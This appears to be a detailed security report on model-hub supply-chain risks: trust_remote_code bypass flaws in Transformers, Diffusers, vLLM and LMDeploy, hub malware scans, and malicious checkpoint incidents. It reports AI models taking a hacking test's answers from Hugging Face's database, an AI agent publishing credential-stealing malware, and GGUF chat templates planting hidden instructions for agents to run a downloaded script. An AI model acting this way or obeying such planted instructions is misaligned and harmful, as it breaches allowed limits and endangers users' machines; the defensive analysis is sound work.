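Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions while the flaw was open. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack also needed the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and because automated builds can download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that the machines with `kernels` were the valuable ones because they had graphics cards and cloud credentials, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from download counts.

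CVE-2026-5241 was a simpler mistake in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. When Transformers loads LightGlue, it also loads a configuration nested inside the main one. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published on 3 June, Transformers read the value of `trust_remote_code` for this inner load from `config.json`. The uploader could therefore turn the option on even when the user had explicitly turned it off.

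#### Two phases of loading in Diffusers

Diffusers loads an image model as a pipeline of several components, and a repository can supply its own Python code for the pipeline. Zaban and Shani explain that loading has two phases. A download function fetches the configuration, checks whether the repository is set up to run its own code, and fetches the other files. The loader then rereads the downloaded configuration and determines separately which code to import. Only the download function enforced `trust_remote_code`. To bypass it, an attacker needed the loader to find code that the download function had missed.

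CVE-2026-44827 was one such situation. When the user named no custom pipeline, the loader converted Python's `None` value into a file name and looked for that file in the repository. The download function did not look for it, so a repository containing the file passed the check and the loader imported it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44827* notes that an ordinary load with no extra arguments was enough. The attacker did not have to alter the configuration, and the user still got a working pipeline.

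CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in the download function, which requested the configuration and the remaining files separately and got the latest version each time. If the owner changed the repository between the two requests, the function checked a harmless configuration and the loader then used a malicious one. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could not reliably target a particular user, but the owner of a popular repository could swap the configuration repeatedly and catch a fraction of the downloads. Users who already had all the files in their cache were safe. Pinning a revision would also have helped, because both requests would have returned the same commit.

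A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user takes the model from one repository and the pipeline code from another. The download function searched the model's repository for the code, found none and let the load continue. In the other two, the user loads the model from a local folder, so Diffusers never called the download function and never reached the check. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* confirms that this happened even with `trust_remote_code=False`. One of the local variants ran Python files stored in the folder. That should worry organisations that copy models to an internal server for safety, because loading the copy involved less checking than loading from the hub.

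Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws they found on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.38.0 on 30 April. That release moved the `trust_remote_code` check to the point where Diffusers loads a module, which fixed all five vulnerabilities.

#### Files copied before the user agreed

A repository can include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. On 1 September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (VU#456290). It reported that Transformers copied this file into the module cache before asking for consent. If the user declined, the file did not run, but it stayed on the disk. CERT/CC warned that Transformers might later run the leftover code while loading a different model that the user trusted.

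Hugging Face disputes that warning in a statement that CERT/CC added on 24 September. The path and module name of each cached file include the full commit identifier of its repository, so two repositories, or two versions of one, cannot share a path. Hugging Face invited the reporter to demonstrate a collision. Its argument looks sound, and without a demonstration the flaw is minor.

Hugging Face corrected the order in version 5.17.0, released on 9 September. In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary load could trigger the copy. From 5.0.0, the user had to request custom generation explicitly to trigger it. Deleting the module cache removes any leftover files without affecting downloaded weights, and Transformers rebuilds the cache when needed.

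### Inference servers that override the setting

An inference server calls Transformers on the operator's behalf, so its developers can get the setting wrong even if Transformers handles it correctly.

LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving language models, always passed `trust_remote_code=True` when it read a model's configuration. According to the advisory in GCVE, operators had no command-line option or environment variable to turn this off. Their only protection was to avoid loading other people's repositories, which is what most people use a model server to do. The reporter found that vLLM and TGI, a server from Hugging Face, both left the option off by default. The reporter guesses that LMDeploy's developers wanted their own InternLM models, which need custom configuration code, to load easily. OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) lists version 0.13.0 as the fix.

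vLLM did give operators the choice, but some of its code ignored it. In CVE-2025-66448, the configuration class for one model family followed `auto_map` and ran whatever it found, even with the option off. GitLab describes how an attacker could use this to keep the malicious code out of sight. The attacker publishes a harmless-looking repository whose `auto_map` points to a second one, and the operator never sees the name of the second.

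OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reported a broader version of the problem in January, as CVE-2026-22807. vLLM loaded `auto_map` modules during start-up without checking `trust_remote_code`. The code ran before the server accepted requests, according to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, so restricting who could send them offered no protection.

CVE-2026-27893 followed in March. The code for two models, one Nemotron and one Kimi, set `trust_remote_code` to `True` when it loaded a component. Both earlier fixes were already in place, but they did not help because they covered different code paths, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026). In vLLM's current documentation, a function that loads classes from repositories has no default value for `trust_remote_code`. Developers who call it must supply a value, but they can still write `True`.

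### One check and several routes to an import

In most of these cases, the developers had written a working check, but it covered only one of the ways the program could import code. Imports through kernels, local folders and vLLM's model files went unchecked. In the Diffusers race condition, the files changed between the check and the import. In LightGlue, the uploader decided whether to trust the code instead of the user, and in LMDeploy the developers did.

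The same pattern appeared when PyTorch restricted pickle but still accepted TorchScript. Pluto Security makes this comparison too, and concludes that developers should assume any function that loads a model can run code, whatever its safety settings.

More flaws of this kind are likely, because new features keep adding ways for repository code to run. Hugging Face introduced downloadable kernels in March 2025, and a rewrite meant to simplify the code that handles them introduced the vulnerability that August. vLLM has separate code for each model architecture it supports, and developers could make the same mistake in any of those files. The most reliable fixes put the trust_remote_code check directly before the import, as Diffusers now does. New features that use the common loading function then get the check automatically, but a feature that imports code in its own way would still bypass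 it.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still worthwhile because it blocks the ordinary attack, which needs no vulnerability. The fake Llama model that JFrog found in November 2026 used `auto_map` as one of its attack routes, and according to ThreatRoundup, that route worked on anyone who loaded the model with the option on. But the option has failed too often to be the only protection when loading a stranger's repository on a machine with valuable credentials. Pluto Security advises loading models in isolated processes that have no production credentials and cannot freely open outside connections.

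### Whether the user chose the risk

Maintainers often respond to these reports by pointing out that the user picked the repository. Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for Transformers warns that downloading files uploaded by others carries a risk. In its reply to CERT/CC, Hugging Face stressed that the unwanted file came from a repository the caller had named. The person who reported the LMDeploy flaw came to accept part of this argument. They had originally described it as remote code execution through the supply chain, but withdrew that description in a note later added to the top of the report, because no attacker connects over the network and the user types the repository's name. In the note, they describe the flaw as an unsafe default and lower its severity score to 5.5 out of 10.

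The argument is reasonable for files that only sit in a cache, and for the Diffusers variant in which the user names a second repository as the source of pipeline code. It is much weaker for CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2025-66448, where the code could come from a repository whose name the user never typed or saw. Even when everything comes from one repository, choosing a model does not mean agreeing to run the Python code that comes with it. Hugging Face created `trust_remote_code` so that users could load a model without running that code, and a program that runs it when the setting is off overrides the user's choice.

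LMDeploy's reporter similarly points out that when `trust_remote_code` is fixed to true, someone who follows a tutorial and types the wrong model name runs a stranger's code. If the option were off by default, they would get an error message instead.

### Reliability of the advisories

A working demonstration proves that a particular version has a flaw. For LMDeploy, reading the source was enough to confirm the flaw, because the Transformers documentation describes what `trust_remote_code` does and LMDeploy always turned it on. The other details in an advisory are less reliable.

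Operators rely most on the list of affected versions. CERT/CC's first note on the cached file listed Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The corrected range is 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so for three weeks an operator running version 5.10 could have read the note and concluded that the flaw did not apply. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) includes too many versions. It lists every version before 5.3.0, although Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to 4.56.0. This error is less harmful because it only leads some people to update unnecessarily.

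Severity scores vary even more. The LightGlue flaw scores 8.0 in GitLab's database and 9.6 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), partly because the two entries rate the attack's difficulty differently. Pluto Security proposed 9.6 for the flaw it reported, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8. For the cached file flaw, the US government's cybersecurity agency assigned 7.8 and Hugging Face 4.3. Hugging Face's score is better justified, because the higher one is based on the attacker taking full control of the machine, while the advisory states that the code does not run without consent.

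CVE counts would not be a fair way to compare projects either. LMDeploy's hard-coded setting has two CVE numbers, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) covers the same mistake, while Vancir's three Diffusers variants share one.

None of these reports identifies a victim. Pluto Security cites a malicious repository that became popular on the hub to support its warning, but that attack relied on users running a script themselves. Zaban and Shani demonstrate what an attacker could do but don't describe a real attack. Attacks through these flaws could be hard to notice because the model loads and works normally, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none.

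A version can also be vulnerable when no advisory exists for it. Pluto Security reported the kernel flaw through the huntr platform, where an automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate, so the researchers had to contact Hugging Face another way. The fix came out in March, but the CVE record appeared 81 days later, in late May. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes about several kernel problems "including a security vulnerability". Operators who installed each new release promptly already had the fix by the time the CVE record gave others a reason to hurry. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly Transformers downloads.

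## Hub-wide measurements of risky formats, custom code and malware

The risk from flaws in formats and loaders depends on how many repositories contain files that could exploit them and how often people download those files. Researchers and security companies have counted both and also searched whole hubs for malware. Their malware totals range from five repositories to more than 50,000 models, mostly because they count different things.

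### Pickle among popular models

Kellas and colleagues surveyed file formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, ending in March 2025. They included only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, so that the many unused uploads would not dominate the results. The sample grew from 2,296 repositories to 16,661. They identified formats by file extension, without opening the files.

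In the last measurement, 44.9 percent of the repositories contained pickle files, and 21 percent offered the model only in that format. The pickle-only repositories were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. A user who avoided unknown uploaders would therefore still have encountered pickle files regularly.

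Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion downloads a month. These downloads are a weaker sign of exposure because many programs, including vLLM, use the safetensors version when there is one. The pickle copy matters mainly when older software or a user's own script loads it.

An earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), also covered unpopular models. It examined 705,991 repositories in July 2024 and reported that over 55 percent of models used pickle-based formats. That percentage appears to be out of about 658,000, a total that counts a repository once for each format it holds. There were also 133,058 repositories with no model.

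Counts of models that use safetensors disagree much more. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, report that 6.6 percent of models released with weights use the format, and Siddiq and colleagues repeat the figure as evidence of low adoption. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) cites more than 700,000 models using it, which would be about a third of a hub with two million. The two figures can't both be right, since 6.6 percent of two million is 132,000. The higher one fits better with the downloads that Kellas and colleagues recorded, so the 6.6 percent probably reflects how Laufer and colleagues recognised the format.

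Newer scans leave pickle's current share unclear. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, sorted 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found that 93 percent were PyTorch models, which can use either pickle or safetensors. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), Düzgün's November 2026 scan parsed 572,184 chat templates. That is roughly one for every six repositories on Hugging Face.

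### Custom loading code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories that include their own Python loading code. They included a repository if it had the `custom_code` tag or a file whose name loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or anything starting with `modeling_`.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
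| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The two figures of 100 percent don't mean that those hubs are more dangerous than the others. OpenMMLab, a collection of mostly computer vision models, has its own loading library, so the researchers included all its repositories automatically. Its 16 repositories must also cover many models each, since Zhao and colleagues counted 2,404 models there in 2024.

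OpenCSG's share probably includes a lot of code copied from other hubs. In August 2024 it gained 3,863 repositories with custom code, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sources in bulk.

On Hugging Face, new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Nearly two thirds of all repositories with custom code are for generating text. Only 1.74 percent of repositories contain custom code, but they include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. This percentage counts every repository equally, however many users it has, so it doesn't measure how often people turn on `trust_remote_code`.

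#### Finding the code that a load can reach

Many repositories contain Python files that never run when a model is loaded, such as training scripts and leftovers from older versions. Siddiq and colleagues used reachability analysis to exclude them. The analysis starts from the files that the loader imports, and a tool called JARVIS identifies the functions those files call, directly or indirectly. The researchers discarded the files this analysis didn't reach, which reduced the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

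JARVIS analyzes the code without running it. Python imports can be determined at run time, so the analysis may miss some files, and Siddiq and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound. The analysis can also overcount, because a function that could run when a model is loaded may not run during an ordinary load.

#### What four tools flagged

The researchers then ran four tools on the remaining files. On Hugging Face they found:

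| Tool | How it searches | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Checks the structure of Python code for risky constructs | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | Compares code with a set of patterns | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used inside PyTorch code, 42% |
| CodeQL | Follows data through the program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that could leak a secret through their timing, 98% |
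| YARA | Searches for known strings and byte sequences | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format, 83% |

None of the most common findings suggests an attack. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false. Bandit reports it because Python skips these checks in its optimised mode, so a programmer shouldn't rely on them for security. Bandit also reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face. Many are probably false alarms, because Bandit flags variables with "token" in their names, which are common in code for language models.

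YARA is the only one of the four tools designed to find malware. After the graphics format, its most common matches were signatures of virtual machine detection. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine to avoid analysis, but a match does not establish that the code is malicious. The study notes this in its results section but wrongly describes the same matches as malicious code in its conclusion.

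Among the less frequent findings, Semgrep flagged 1,557 uses of pickle in PyTorch code and 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code, and Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face as unsafe because the code didn't pin a revision. The Python code in a repository with safetensors weights can therefore still load a pickle file or fetch files that have changed since the user reviewed them.

Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL mainly look for coding mistakes that an outsider could exploit. A malicious uploader doesn't need a mistake, because `trust_remote_code` runs whatever the uploader wrote. The number of flagged repositories therefore measures coding quality and is a poor guide to how many repositories are malicious.

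Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, and none reported anything in the reachable code. This is weak evidence that the code was clean, since these tools mostly inspect model files and not the Python code next to them.

### Safeguards on the five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues also compared what the hubs do to protect users, as of October 2025.

| Hub | Who can publish | Automatic malware scanning | Warnings |
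|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone; badges confirm an organisation's identity | Several scanners on every upload | Labels on scanned files and banners about custom code |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | A warning about `trust_remote_code` after the download |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose changes pass a maintainer's review | None documented | None documented |
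| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

The comparison relies on documentation and observable behaviour, so a hub could have scanners it doesn't mention. No hub fully isolated custom code while it loaded.

Hugging Face does the most automatic checking, but it scans files after they go online, so someone may download a file before it is scanned. OpenMMLab is the only one of the five where a person reviews the code before publication, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for two million. When OpenCSG copies a repository from a hub that scans its files, users of the copy may not see the original hub's warnings, so they have good reason to check the source repository too.

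### Searches for malware

Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a detection system that the financial technology company Ant Group ran for over three months on its internal copy of Hugging Face. MalHug decompiles pickle files and the Lambda layers in Keras models without running them, then traces whether data can flow from a sensitive source to a dangerous function, for example from environment variables to a network request. It also searches for known malicious patterns. Researchers reviewed the results by hand and identified 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle formats and 15 in Keras.

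The security company Protect AI looks for a broader range of problems. Its *Taking Security at Face Value* reported that an early scan of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. By April 2025, the company was scanning the hub as a partner of Hugging Face. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported that scans of 4.47 million model versions had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

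Two later projects ran the models and monitored their behavior. Ali and Case recorded each model's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. Their system reported a model only if they formed a harmful sequence. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) applied a similar approach to PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025.

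Düzgün's scan in November 2026 covered the most repositories and found the fewest malicious ones.

| Search | Examined on Hugging Face | Reported | Per 100,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early scan | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 models that could run code | About 840 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 repositories | 91 malicious models | 13 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | About 3,700 |
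| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 model files | 23 suspicious models | 29 |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 new models | 41 malicious models | 39 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models | 0.15 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 20,000. They don't form a trend over time, because each search used a different definition of a dangerous model and examined different files.

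#### Capability and intent

Protect AI's definition of "unsafe" explains most of the gap. It covers any ability to run arbitrary code, "regardless of intent", because an attacker can make a harmful payload look innocent. This is sensible for deciding what to load, but it doesn't give an estimate of the number of attackers. The total of 352,000 also counts issues rather than models, with an average of almost seven issues per model.

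MalHug's intermediate results show how much the count of dangerous calls depends on the definition of "dangerous". Its first filter found 3,960 uses of risky functions in model files. Of these, 3,775 were calls to `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use among them.

JFrog (2025) gives the example of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Some scanners mark a YOLO model as unsafe because it uses `getattr` to fetch its own image-processing function. JFrog analysed all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and concluded that more than 96 percent were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in this result, but MalHug's experience with `getattr` is consistent with it.

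Protect AI's public database has the same limits when researchers use it to measure exposure. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 flagged models from it in January 2026 and searched public GitHub code for their names. They found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. The most referenced was a tiny model from Hugging Face itself that developers mainly use in automated tests. Ultralytics' own YOLO11 model was also on the list.

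The study shows that developers keep using models after a scanner has flagged them. It doesn't show that 5,040 projects contain malware, and Nguyen and colleagues call the models vulnerable, not malicious. The researchers don't explain why the database listed far fewer models than the April 2025 figure of 51,700. Hugging Face may have removed some, or Protect AI may have changed its rules or left out models that were only suspicious.

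#### Test uploads by researchers

Even a count limited to models that actually run hostile commands includes many that were never meant to cause harm, because security researchers upload demonstrations to test scanners or prove that an attack works. Zhao and colleagues included such proofs of concept in their 91 malicious models but put them in a separate category.

Some uploads are hard to classify as malicious or harmless. Ten of the 91 models came from one account, with the label "for research use" and a warning not to download them. They still opened reverse shells to addresses in several countries. A model that JFrog examined only started the Windows calculator, a common harmless way to prove that a file can run commands. JFrog considered it malicious because an attacker could easily replace the calculator with a harmful program.

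Ali and Case's stricter definition excludes many demonstrations. When they ran 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious examples, 23 worked but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Their search of the hubs still found 41 models that met the definition, and they describe two of these as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and had been downloaded 108 times when their system detected it three days after upload. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out.

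Two cases among 105,000 new models is probably the best available estimate of how often attackers upload working malware in the formats this search covered. The estimate is very rough because a few more or fewer discoveries would change the rate severalfold.

#### Formats and removals

Each search could find only attacks in the formats it examined. Zhao and colleagues considered GGUF safe from code injection and limited MalHug's model analysis to pickle, Keras and TensorFlow. Ali and Case's list of supported formats also omits GGUF. Düzgün searched GGUF files for hostile chat templates and for programs hidden after the weights. The other searches would have missed all five of his findings, and his total doesn't cover malicious pickle files.

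A scan on a single day also misses whatever the hub has already removed. The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 belonged to a group of 13 repositories, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face disabled all 13 that day, two days before Düzgün's scan, which found fewer than half as many on the entire hub.

Removals can also distort trends. Zhao and colleagues found more malicious uploads from the first half of 2024 than from earlier periods and suggested that attacks were becoming more frequent or sophisticated. They may be right, but the hub was also growing, and there had been more time to remove older malicious models before MalHug began scanning.

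#### No detections on ModelScope and Kaggle

Ali and Case also ran 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data science site, and detected nothing malicious. At Hugging Face's rate, they should have found about 16 malicious models, so researchers and attackers together probably upload fewer of them to these two hubs. The result is almost no evidence that real malware is rarer there, because Hugging Face's rate of two cases per 105,000 models predicts less than one case among 40,000 models.

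### Models and attacks outside the counts

Counts of formats and custom code measure exposure fairly reliably, because anyone can check whether a repository contains a pickle or Python file. But they cover only what the researchers could download. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out about 55,000 models with restricted access. None of these studies covers private registries, where companies keep their own models and copies of public ones, and Siddiq and colleagues caution that security there may differ.

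Running a model in a test may not trigger a hidden payload. The *Lifecycle-Aware* study excluded 12 percent of its files because they needed additional software. Ali and Case's system initially missed five of the 84 known malicious examples for the same reason, and four more because they targeted Windows and the tests ran on Linux. An attacker could also write a payload that runs only on a particular date or on a particular victim's machine.

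Malware counts are least informative about new kinds of attack. Düzgün found no earlier public report of attackers combining a program appended to a GGUF file with a chat template changed days later. A search the year before would probably have found no such attacks, even if some existed, because nobody had written a check for them. These searches also cannot detect attacks that alter a model's weights, because those attacks need no malicious code.

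## Incident reports: malicious checkpoints on public hubs

Incident reports are more useful than counts of malicious repositories for understanding how attacks reached people, because each report follows one uploader and describes what the files did and what a user had to do to trigger them. Researchers described at least eight attack campaigns between early 2025 and November 2026.

### Pickle files that gave an attacker remote access

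In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face repositories whose PyTorch files opened a reverse shell to a hard-coded IP address. The pickle in each file was damaged shortly after the malicious instructions, so the code ran before loading failed with an error. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used to find dangerous pickle files, first checked whether a file was valid. In ReversingLabs' tests, it stopped at the damage and didn't report the dangerous call that came before it.

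ReversingLabs reported the two models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to recognise threats in damaged files. The models may never have endangered anyone. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open their archives. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept and gave no download count.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, covers several PyTorch files from a single account but does not date the uploads. Loading one of them downloaded and started a program that gave the attacker control of a Linux machine. The program was built with VShell, a remote control tool originally meant for security testers. One of the files fetched the program from the same Hugging Face repository, so a company that allows its servers to download models would probably have allowed this download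 too. Hugging Face already showed a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 mentions no victims or download figures.

A third pickle file appeared on 27 March 2026, in a repository posing as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. Its 108 downloads in three days suggest it was one of the two real-world cases Ali and Case found. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not finished, and the hub removed the repository after the researchers reported it. The uploader had changed the repository a dozen times in two days, apparently while still working on the attack. The organisation's name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests this could have been a test, but anyone who loaded the file while the server was listening would have given whoever ran the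 server control of their machine.

A simple file-size check would have exposed the March file. Its settings described a 24-layer model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but the weight file was 10.2 KB. The three pickle files whose sizes Rapid7 lists were even smaller, at 495, 495 and 1,583 bytes.

### A fake OpenAI release

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that could deliver malware without a dangerous file format. On 7 May 2026, the security company found a copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released, under an account with no connection to OpenAI. The uploader had copied the model card almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

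The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal loader. It then fetched a command from a public web page and ran it without showing it to the user. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and some saved server logins. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without an error message. Because the command came from an outside page, the attacker could change what the script did without changing the repository, so pinning a revision would not have prevented such a change.

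The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names following one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The attacker probably faked the figures, which would have misled anyone who took popularity as a sign of safety.

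HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same page. The repositories used the names of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. The account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### Trust in the hub after the July breach

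A user could have avoided the fake Privacy Filter by checking the account name, but that check is reliable only if the hub itself is intact, which the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 put in doubt. OpenAI (2026) stated that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken the solutions to a hacking test from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with public models. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it later reported no unauthorised commits or packages in its software supply chain and no database writes from the machines it had examined. Dubach notes that this doesn't prove the intruder lacked write access. The models were looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's weights, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an intruder with other aims would do. Organisations can protect themselves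 by storing the hashes of approved files outside the hub, so that an intruder who replaces a file on the hub can't also replace its hash.

### Cryptocurrency mining through fake Qwen2 models

The next large campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 test models, apparently to attract operators of Xinference and GPUStack, two programs for serving models.

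The attack exploited no vulnerability and worked only if the operator had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also deleted other people's miners from the machine, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

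Pluto Security discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a version whose script could break out of a container (an isolated environment for running software) and take over the host server. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main model, but a copy from another account was still available.

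By 28 October the main model had 28,412 downloads, almost nine tenths of the campaign's total of more than 32,000. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged it. The outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what this Python code did. The campaign also involved ModelScope, so attackers were not ignoring that site, even though Ali and Case's check there in the spring had come back clean.

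### An AI agent that published its own malware

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole credentials. The model had also exposed its maker's secrets in a test run. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog attributes the campaign with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

Besides the `auto_map` route, the fake Llama model had two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to escape the engine rendering it. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that prevents the escape. A server that renders templates with ordinary Jinja would have been exposed even with `trust_remote_code` off.

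The code collected passwords and keys from the program's environment, and the token that identifies a server within a Kubernetes cluster, then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that watches for connections to suspicious addresses could easily miss this, because model servers contact Hugging Face all the time. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers download from the hub but blocking uploads.

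About five hours after the first model, the same account published a second one under a new user name. It posed as a Mistral model, had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The model searched for the folders and database settings of what looks like one particular model-serving platform, so the agent or its operator may have had a specific target.

Only two of the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled that day posed as usable models. Nine were malformed repositories for testing how a tokenizer loads, and the names of the other two suggest they were meant for stolen data. The number of repositories therefore overstates the campaign's size, although it shows how quickly an agent can try variations.

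### Trojans and hidden instructions in GGUF models

Düzgün published a report on the scan three days later through the security project Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 GGUF repositories that held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün found five malicious models, or about 2 per 100,000 GGUF repositories. They came from two accounts, and all five were advertised as models without refusals.

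| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| `Mir2k` | `Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF` | 1,488 |
| `Mir2k` | `Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF` | 458 |
| `timdedid` | Three copies of one small Qwen3 model | 482 |
| Total | | 2,428 |

The figures for the individual models come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

#### The Mir2k models

On 22 November the new `Mir2k` account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The owner was probably reserving names that people would search for once those models came out. Over the next two days the account filled the other two with models that worked normally.

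Each file also contained a Windows program, stored after the weights, where llama.cpp and similar software do not read. Loading the model therefore could not start the program. The attacker needed the chat template to start it, and the template was still harmless at this point.

On 26 November the owner replaced the templates in both files. The new templates added an instruction, invisible to users, that told the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Copying that line into PowerShell extracted and started the hidden program. The owner replaced the templates again about nine hours later, according to Faisal. The first version worked only if the model was in one particular folder, while the second searched all of the user's files for the model, according to ThreatRoundup.

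The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, lets an attacker control the computer remotely. KIberblick reports that it steals saved passwords from three browsers, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. It restarts every ten minutes, and ending its process crashes Windows. People who downloaded either model can look for a folder named `ollie` in their Windows application data, but KIberblick warns that not finding one doesn't prove the computer is clean.

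#### The timdedid models

The `timdedid` account aimed its models at people who work in computer security and relied on software agents to carry out the attack. If the user's last message contained a phrase that begins many ordinary questions, the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

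Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files. KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and data after the weights, and can rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was only days old, so it advised reading the code first and running the tool in isolation.

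### Why one check at download is not enough

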